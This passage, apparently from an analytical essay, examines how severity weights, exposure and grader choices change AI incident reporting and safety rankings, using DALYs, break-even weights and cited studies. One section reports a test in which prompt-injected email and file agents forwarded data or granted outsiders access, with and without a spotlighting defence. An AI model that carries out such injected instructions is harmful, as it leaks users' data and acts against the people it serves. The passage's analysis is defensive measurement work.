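Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The test can't show how often the criteria give the right answer, because Gomez and colleagues chose the cases themselves and had no independent list of which ones deserved escalation. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently. They tested only their own criteria, so their criticisms of the EU and Californian laws are based on reading the texts and considering what the laws would miss.

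The severity scale handles the deepfake and psychological cases poorly. Each case scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, because the level descriptions don't cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. The scale also has no way to combine categories, so several level 3 harms never add up to a level 4. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both cases passed the level 4 test once they assessed the incidents as clusters. That result is hard to reconcile with the scores, and the decision to escalate seems to have rested more on judgement than on the written scale.

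Counting three level 3 scores as one level 4 would be simple, but it would only make sense if level 3 were equally bad in every category. It could also count the same distress twice, once as psychological harm and once as a violation of dignity. It would be better to define level 4 for psychological harm directly, for example by how many people can no longer work or look after themselves, and for how long.

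### Four ways to miss harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that cause incident rules to miss serious problems, one of which is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone design a biological weapon, or discover that the model's parameters have been stolen, without ever learning what happens next. By the time somebody confirms an injury, it may be too late to prevent more.

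Gomez and colleagues cite the wrong part of California's SB 53. They cite section 1107(d)(1) and say that stolen parameters count only after "death, bodily injury, or property damage". In the enacted law, section 1107 is part of the Labor Code's whistleblower rules, and its definition of a critical safety incident is in subdivision (c). The definition that applies to reporting is in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code, and the duty to report is in section 22757.13. Only the whistleblower definition mentions property, so if a theft of parameters led to $500 million of damage but injured nobody, the developer wouldn't have to report it as a theft. The gap is therefore wider than Gomez and colleagues describe. They are right that deception is the only Californian trigger that doesn't require harm, although they cite the wrong section for that too.

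The second pattern is assessing incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, according to figures Gomez and colleagues cite. Each image might score level 2 or 3, but together they might reach level 4 or 5. Suppose the threshold is 1 DALY and 1,000 people each lose 0.067 DALYs, as Maya did. Applying the threshold to each case produces no reports, although the total loss is 67 DALYs, more than the loss from a death at age 40. Adding the losses first would produce a report.

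Some thresholds are also hard to test. To recognise a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, a developer has to know which laws are relevant and what a breach would look like in its data. California's figures are clear, but a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall far below them. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in DORA, the EU's rules on digital failures in finance. Its measurable thresholds include effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of over 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

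The last pattern is treating an ongoing condition as a single event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress. This condition has no start or end date to report, so counting it as an incident would trigger an alarm indefinitely, while excluding it would leave officials uninformed. The figure is evidence of a hazard affecting many people, but it doesn't show how much of the distress ChatGPT caused, since some of these people would have been ill anyway.

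### Remedies and what they require of reporters

Clustering incidents by cause would address harms that accumulate. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a technical fault, a model capability or a context of use within a set time period. Developers would have to log small incidents, investigate their causes and share data with competitors, since the same problem may affect several companies' models. They would still miss some clusters. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, which AI companies' own data wouldn't have revealed. The time period also has to be limited, because almost any small harm will reach the threshold if the cluster covers enough years.

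Reporting triggers that apply before harm occurs have a precedent in public health. World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such triggers for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. The list of triggers has to be short to limit false alarms. If a company monitors a billion conversations and wrongly flags one in a million, its staff must check 1,000 false alarms.

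For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects some losses and raises an alarm when they exceed an agreed level. AI companies would have to agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then set a limit for each. This is probably the most burdensome of the three, because it requires constantly analysing sensitive conversations. It also requires enough data to establish a normal level, which few organisations except the largest developers have.

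A threshold based only on change can miss a harm that is large but steady. If an alarm goes off only after a 20% rise, 500,000 people in distress every week will never trigger it as long as the number stays the same. Officials would also need to limit both the rate and the total. In Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for suicide-related conversations, the rate of bad responses fell while their number rose, so officials who limited only the rate would have seen only an improvement.

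Voluntary reporting can collect some incidents that fall below a legal threshold. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a threshold at major harm would have excluded nearly all of them. NASA's confidential reporting system for US aviation has received more than two million reports, helped by limits on using them to punish people. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete closely and might also decline to take part, so mandatory reporting is still necessary for the most serious incidents.

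### A severity-weighted record of driverless cars

Weighting incidents by severity could help people notice when a problem is becoming more serious, even if the number of incidents isn't rising. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) applies this weighting to 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025.

| Grade | Weight | Incidents | Total weight |
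|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly totals. The number of incidents showed no clear trend (p = 0.775), while the severity-weighted total appeared to rise (p = 0.078). The evidence for that rise is weak. If there were no real trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. They suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher-impact events.

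The grades support only a weak conclusion because 96% of the incidents were graded negligible or minor, the two lowest grades. The weighted trend therefore depends mostly on the choice between those two grades and on three incidents graded substantial. Only one of the three was a driverless-car accident, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The others involved the Waze navigation app during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

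The grades also measure the wrong thing, because they come from a field for an incident's impact on national security. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this field missed known deaths. Neither a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016 nor the Uber crash that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 was graded severe. Both happened in the first half of the period, so giving each a weight of 50 would lower the slope by about 0.016 a month. That is more than the reported rise of 0.011 a month, so the trend would be slightly downwards.

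The study doesn't establish that severity weighting revealed a rise that the plain count missed. In another of its models, the number of incidents rose by about 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues say the two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the models measure time in different units, but changing the units can't change a p-value. The slope and variance they report for the count also imply a p-value far below 0.775.

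California's records are a better source for driverless cars. Companies that test them there must report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the collision counts in these records. For severity, Abraham and colleagues recommend established injury scales such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which would have put the fatal crashes in the top grades.

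## How the choice of metric changes which mitigation ranks first

Weights matter most when a developer uses them to decide what to fix, because a different metric can send the same budget to a different group of people. In this invented example, a developer can afford one of four mitigations, which all cost the same. In a year they would have these effects:

- Mitigation A prevents 10,000 episodes of distress, each a loss of 0.01 DALYs.
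- Mitigation B prevents five separate deaths, each a loss of 30 DALYs.
- Mitigation C prevents 20 lasting injuries with a disability weight of 0.3 and a duration of 50 years, each a loss of 15 DALYs.
- Mitigation D cuts the chance of an event that would kill a million people by one in a million. Each death in that event would be a loss of 40 DALYs.

| Metric | A | B | C | D | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
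| Incidents prevented | 10,000 | 5 | 20 | 0.000001 | A |
| Expected deaths prevented | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Expected DALYs prevented | 100 | 150 | 300 | 40 | C |
| Deaths per event raised to the power 1.2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 15.8 | D |

Each metric ranks a different mitigation first, based on the same facts. The count of incidents ignores severity, and neither metric based on deaths counts the 20 lasting injuries that C prevents. D ranks first under the last metric because a million deaths at once count as 15.8 million.

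Only DALYs count the health protected by each of the four mitigations, which is a good reason to start from them. But DALY totals also depend on the analyst's choices. At a 3% discount rate, the totals become 155 for C, 100 for A, 99 for B and 23 for D. A moves just ahead of B because discounting doesn't reduce the DALYs from distress that ends within the year. An analyst could also use the US road-safety fractions, which value a severe injury at 0.266 of a death and a serious one at 0.105. The 20 injuries C prevents then count as 5.3 deaths if they are severe or 2.1 if they are serious, and C ranks above B only if they are severe.

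### Break-even weights

If one mitigation prevents n₁ harms of weight w₁ and another prevents n₂ harms of weight w₂, they tie when

n₁w₁ = n₂w₂, so w₁ = n₂w₂ / n₁

In the example, let w be the disability weight of an injury, x the DALYs lost in an episode of distress, and a the exponent on deaths. The main break-even values are:

- C and B: 20 × 50 × w = 150, so w = 0.15
- A and C: 10,000 × x = 300, so x = 0.03
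- D and B: 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)ᵃ = 5, so a = 1 + (log₁₀ 5)/6, or about 1.12

C falls behind B if the injury weight is below 0.15, half the figure in the example. The GBD's uncertainty interval for a treated spinal injury below the neck starts at 0.198, so C would stay ahead throughout that interval. B would rank first at a weight of 0.10, which answers from people living with such injuries might support.

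A overtakes C if an episode of distress amounts to more than 0.03 DALYs. With the GBD's weight of 0.133 for moderate anxiety, 0.01 DALYs is about 27 days of anxiety and 0.03 DALYs is about 82 days. The developer therefore needs to know whether a typical episode lasts one month or three, and could find out by following up with some of the people affected.

Although the break-even exponent of 1.12 is close to 1, it makes a million deaths in one event count as more than five million. The case for any exponent above 1 is weak, for the reasons given in the discussion of rare catastrophes. D's rank also depends on differences in probability too small for any test to detect. In DALYs, D would tie with B if it cut the chance of the event by 3.75 in a million instead of one in a million, and with C if it cut it by 7.5 in a million.

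Varying one number at a time can make a ranking look more robust than it is. Suppose the injury weight is 0.2 and an episode of distress counts as 0.025 DALYs. Neither figure crosses its break-even value, but with both, C averts 200 DALYs and A averts 250, so A ranks first. An analyst should therefore also vary the uncertain numbers together.

### Fewer successful attacks but graver outcomes

A similar reversal may have occurred in tests of AI agents that handle email, calendars and files. Benchmarks for such agents usually record only whether an attempt to hijack the agent succeeded. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) instead graded the worst action the agent took on a scale from 0 to 6. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, an older, cheaper model, in 50 test episodes without a defence and 50 with a defence called spotlighting.

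| Level | Worst outcome of the episode | No defence | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | 15 | 19 |
| 1 | Attempted harm, but a control blocked it | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Reversible, affects only the user | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Irreversible, affects only the user | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Reaches another person or shared data | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | Gives someone new access or powers | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | A chain of increasingly serious actions | 1 | 2 |

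The defence looks helpful on the benchmark's own metric, as the success rate fell from 48% to 40%. It also looks helpful if the analyst adds up the level numbers, because the total falls from 138 to 125. However, episodes at the two most severe levels rose from one to three. If each level from 3 upwards counts ten times as much as the one below, the total rises from 1,304 to 2,344 and the defence looks harmful.

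The break-even weight is easier to discuss than either set of numbers. Suppose level 4 counts as 1 and both of the gravest levels count as g. The level 3 episodes cancel out, so the two columns tie when 30 + g = 24 + 3g, which gives g = 3. For anyone who thinks the gravest outcomes are more than three times as bad as a level 4 outcome, the defended agent did more harm in these tests.

The numbers are far too small to show that the defence makes outcomes graver. If the defence had no effect on them, four grave episodes would still split three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time. The fall in the success rate is only four episodes out of 50, which could also easily be chance. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges that the estimates for the highest levels rest on few episodes and that the tests cover only one type of attack.

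The levels also classify actions by type, not by what the victim lost. Sending a company's trade secrets to a stranger is level 4, while giving a stranger access to a lunch menu is level 5. A defender would need to know what was in the files before deciding whether g is above 3.

The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of weights. Owiredu-Ashley's main grades come from a program with fixed rules. Three language models also graded a sample of 188 episodes, including every harmful one. They agreed closely with each other (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three gave level 4 to every episode the program had graded level 6. With that change alone, the comparison becomes 31 level 4 episodes against 26 level 4 episodes and one level 5 episode, and the break-even weight rises from 3 to 5.

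A second defence in the study, a filter that removed risky tools from the agent, cut the success rate from 40% to 0% in 55 episodes. One episode still counted as harmful on the severity scale because the agent reached an outsider through a tool that the benchmark's check didn't cover. That is a good reason to distrust the 0%, but it doesn't change the ranking. The filter is better under any weights that increase with severity, because harmful episodes fell from 27 to 1, those at level 4 or above fell from 24 to 1, and none reached level 5 with or without it.

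### Unsafe answers that became less harmful

A failure rate can also understate an improvement. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared two ways of training OpenAI's models. Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request fully or refuse it. Safe-completion training rewards the model for giving as much help as the safety rules allow, such as general advice without dangerous details.

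The researchers tested both approaches on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. A model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the harmfulness of the unsafe ones from negligible to high. In a controlled experiment, where the models differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were less harmful for every type of request.

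Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety rules then rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The second row of the table compares two released models, o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training.

| Comparison | Answers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe | Relative fall | Relative fall in clearly unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | 13% to 10% | 23% | 33% |
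| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 15% to 10% | 33% | 50% |

Safe-completion training ranks above refusal training on both failure rate and severity-weighted failures, so weighting by severity changes the size of its lead but not the ranking. The two measures may disagree on malicious requests about illegal activity. In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to these requests, so refusal training ranks first by failure rate. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably less serious, so weighting by severity might change that ranking.

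The largest difference in severity was on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model could lower this share by adding mild failures, but GPT-5 Thinking would need to give about 2.9 times as many unsafe answers as o3 to match its number of moderate or high harm answers. It gave fewer unsafe answers than o3, and therefore also fewer of moderate or high harm.

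The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking can't isolate the effect of the training, because the models also differ in design, data and general ability. The harm grades also combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so they are closer to expected harm than to severity. Multiplying them by a separate probability of harm would count likelihood twice.

Safe-completion training uses a severity-weighted metric in its reward. Each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The safety score is 0 for severe or definite violations and intermediate for mild or borderline ones. The reward is the product of the two scores, so an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.45. Whoever designs the safety score therefore decides how much helpfulness can make up for a borderline violation,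 and the model learns this tradeoff.

### Equal failure rates and unequal exposure

Two systems can fail equally often and still contribute very different amounts of harm if one has many more users. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on invented conversations in which American teenagers raised mental-health problems. They estimated a monthly burden of potential harm for each model:

burden = monthly interactions × average of (severity × shortfall)

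Severity is 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1, depending on how urgently the teenager's problem needs action. The weights come from expert judgement. The shortfall is how far a reply falls below competent support, averaged over five skills such as building trust. The table gives the results for conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
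| Replies below the "Good" standard | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1 |
| Estimated platform share | 59% | 3% | 20 |
| Monthly interactions | 46,200 | 2,300 | 20 |
| Estimated burden | 15,900 | 1,200 | 14 |

The two models have the same failure rate, but OpenAI's has about 14 times the burden of Anthropic's, mainly because far more teenagers use it. OpenAI's model has 20 times the interactions, so its burden per interaction is roughly a third lower. The failure rate doesn't reflect this difference in burden per interaction because it counts replies below the standard without measuring how far below they are or how urgent the case was.

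A school choosing a chatbot should compare the burden per interaction, which favours GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator deciding which company's failures to investigate should compare the total burden, which is larger for that same model. If both companies could cut their shortfall by 10% at the same cost, OpenAI's cut would prevent about 14 times as much potential harm as the other company's.

These figures are rough. Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers have such conversations, estimated platform shares from proxies, and relied on a language model's judgements, which matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled replies. The researchers did not estimate how many teenagers were harmed. Their row for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash is also hard to use. Its 10% platform share should give it about a sixth of GPT-5.6 Sol's interactions, or roughly 8,000 a month, but the table lists 14,000.

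Exposure also affects which type of failure to fix within a single model. In another example, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, failed to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Two entries in their main table don't follow from this formula, because the refusal rates and results for sexual content and violence have changed places. An appendix to the same paper has them the right way round. These are the recalculated figures:

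| Category | Requests not refused | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |

With the correct figures, sexual content is the most common failure, almost ten times as common as violence, although the two have similar failure rates. With the swapped figures, violence would appear to be the most common. Counting exposure leaves the order of the four categories unchanged but makes the gaps between them much larger. Failures on sexual content are about nine times as frequent as failures on self-harm in the test, but about 1,000 times as frequent in estimated use.

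That ratio is also the break-even severity weight. A developer who could halve failures in only one category should choose self-harm over sexual content if the average self-harm failure is more than about 1,000 times as bad. This is plausible if some self-harm failures contribute to deaths and most of the sexual content is text between consenting adults, but refusal rates provide no evidence of either. Yu and colleagues also say the usage data are biased, and they treat the estimates only as a guide to rough magnitudes.

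### When severity weights change little

Severity weights made very little difference in a test of an AI system that answers questions about UK building rules. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) gave each of 150 questions a weight of 3 if a wrong answer could endanger life, 2 if it affected compliance and 1 otherwise. Across 97 test runs, weighting raised the error rate by an average of half a percentage point. In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the uncertainty interval for the change included zero. An average shift that small would reorder only systems that were nearly tied.

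Weighting raised the error rate by only about 4%, partly because the weights limited how much it could rise. Weighting can multiply an error rate by at most the highest weight divided by the average weight. The 150 weights add up to 386, an average of 2.57, and the highest is 3, so the largest possible increase was about 17%. The rate could have fallen much further, by 61% if all the errors had been on questions with a weight of 1. The small change therefore shows that the system made mistakes on dangerous and harmless questions at similar rates.

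The weights were unreliable, which may have hidden a real difference. When the questions were rated again without reference to the original weights, only 91 of the 150 ratings matched (kappa = 0.226). If many questions have the wrong weight, dangerous and harmless ones get mixed together, and the weighted rate moves towards the unweighted rate. The study also covers only one system, so it doesn't show that severity is unimportant for others, especially those whose rare errors are much worse than their common ones.

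### When a ranking survives any weights

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that, when an index is a weighted sum of scores, one option stays ahead of another under every set of weights only if it is at least as good on every component. As with counts at each severity grade, an analyst can check this without choosing weights, even when the components are ordinal.

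Their main example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which at the time gave equal weight to health, education and income. Australia scored about 0.006 higher than Sweden, and Ireland scored higher than Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three components, so no weights could reverse their order. Ireland was ahead of Canada on only two, and shifting five percentage points of weight from education and five from income to health put Canada ahead. The size of a gap in the index therefore doesn't show whether the ranking depends on the weights.

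Of all 15,576 pairs of countries, 69.8% kept the same order whatever the weights. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, only four of 45 pairs did. Countries near the top have similar scores, so small advantages on different components can offset each other.

Rankings are more often robust to changes in the weights when the components rise and fall together. Foster, McGillivray and Seth explore this link in *Composite Indices* using Kendall's tau. With two grades of harm and no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order under any weights is (1 + τ)/2. Suppose developers rank models by their mild failures and again by their severe ones, and the two rankings have a tau of 0.8. Then 90% of pairs keep their order under any weights, compared with 50% if tau is 0.

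A better model may fail less at every grade, but mitigations for AI harms will often lack this advantage because each usually targets one kind of harm. Mitigations A, B and C each prevent a harm that the other two don't, so any of them could rank first under suitable weights. B ranks above D under all weights that value every death equally and score D by its expected deaths, because B prevents five deaths and D prevents an expected one.

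Even when the severity weights don't matter, the counts may be uncertain. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took the questions from each of five safety benchmarks and scored the answers with the methods of all five. They ranked 13 open models under these combinations, leaving out one scoring method that rated nearly every answer unsafe. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models modified to remove their tendency to refuse were always among the four least safe. Between them, the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance varied over nine places. Changing the scoring method typically changed the unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, though the evidence for that difference is only suggestive.

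Small changes in a grader's instructions can also change rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) had one language model grade the same answers under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe of six models under every version, but GLM-5 ranked as safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some versions and less safe under others. A developer comparing two similar mitigations should therefore vary the grader's instructions as well as the severity weights.

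### Reporting a ranking that depends on the weights

When no option is best on every component, an analyst can limit the weights to those people find reasonable. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, propose that people agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component, then check which comparisons hold throughout that range. In the example with four mitigations, a panel might agree that the injury weight is between 0.2 and 0.4 and that an episode of distress counts for at most 0.015 DALYs. C then prevents at least 200 DALYs and A at most 150, so C ranks above A and B throughout the range, and the panel doesn't need to agree on exact weights.

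If the ranking reverses within the agreed range, the analyst can report the share of weights under which each option ranks first. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, developed such a method for groups whose members can't or won't state their preferences. It describes the weights that would make each option preferred, so members don't have to provide their own. An extension, *SMAA-2*, covers every rank, not just the first, and both versions can include uncertainty about the effects as well as the weights. Researchers have also tested the approach on decisions about the benefits and risks of medicines, including warfarin. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* describes the resulting probabilities as simple to interpret, though harder to calculate.

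Suppose the panel agrees only that the injury weight lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the analyst treats every value in that range as equally likely. The next table shows how often each mitigation would prevent the most DALYs under three assumptions about distress.

| DALYs per episode of distress | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.02 | 6% | 13% | 81% | 0% |
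| Anywhere from 0 to 0.04 | 36% | 6% | 57% | 0% |

C is the most likely winner each time, but A's share rises sixfold when the top of the range for distress doubles. The percentages are therefore only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them, so an analyst should publish both. They measure the probability that a mitigation is really the best only if there is evidence for treating the values in each range as equally likely.

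*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), a study of indices that compare countries' progress in AI, found that fixing only the order of the weights made rankings more stable. The same approach works badly for harms that occur in very different numbers, even though allowing every weight that keeps the harms in the right order might seem more neutral. Suppose a death counts as 1, an injury can have any weight from 0 to 1, and an episode of distress can have any weight from 0 up to that of the injury. If the analyst draws each weight evenly from its range, A ranks first more than 99% of the time. The average weight for an episode of distress is then a quarter of the weight for a death, which nobody on the panel would accept. Ranges have to come from evidence about the harms, such as published disability weights or interviews with people who have experienced them.

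The decision determines which changes in a ranking matter. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, show that a ranking can look fragile when changing the weights only swaps items near the bottom. Their measure gives partial credit to weights that produce a similar ranking, and users decide which differences count. A developer with money for one mitigation can ignore changes below first place. A developer with money for two needs to know whether a different mitigation enters the top two, but not which of the two ranks first.

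Chen and Jagadish also stress that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the right one. For example, a count of deaths ranks B first whatever weight anyone gives to injuries, because it ignores injuries. The same limitation applies to NOHARM's choice of weights.

*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compares 17 ways of combining five indicators for ten fictitious countries. Thirteen of them gave rankings close to those from a simple average, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99, and the differences in rank mostly affected countries with uneven scores. The review recommends the simplest transparent method when rankings are stable. When they aren't, it recommends asking whether a single index is justified and publishing the components alongside the index. The four mitigations are an extreme case of uneven scores, since each works well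 against one kind of harm and does nothing about most of the others.

A useful report on this example would therefore list the distress, deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk that each mitigation prevents. It would also state that C prevents the most DALYs unless the injury weight is below 0.15 or an episode of distress amounts to more than 0.03 DALYs, and that combinations of smaller errors could also reverse the order. If the developer can delay the decision, it can use these figures to choose what to study first. Learning how long the distress lasts could change the choice between A and C, whereas a slightly better estimate of D's tiny probability almost certainly wouldn't change which mitigation prevents the most DALYs.
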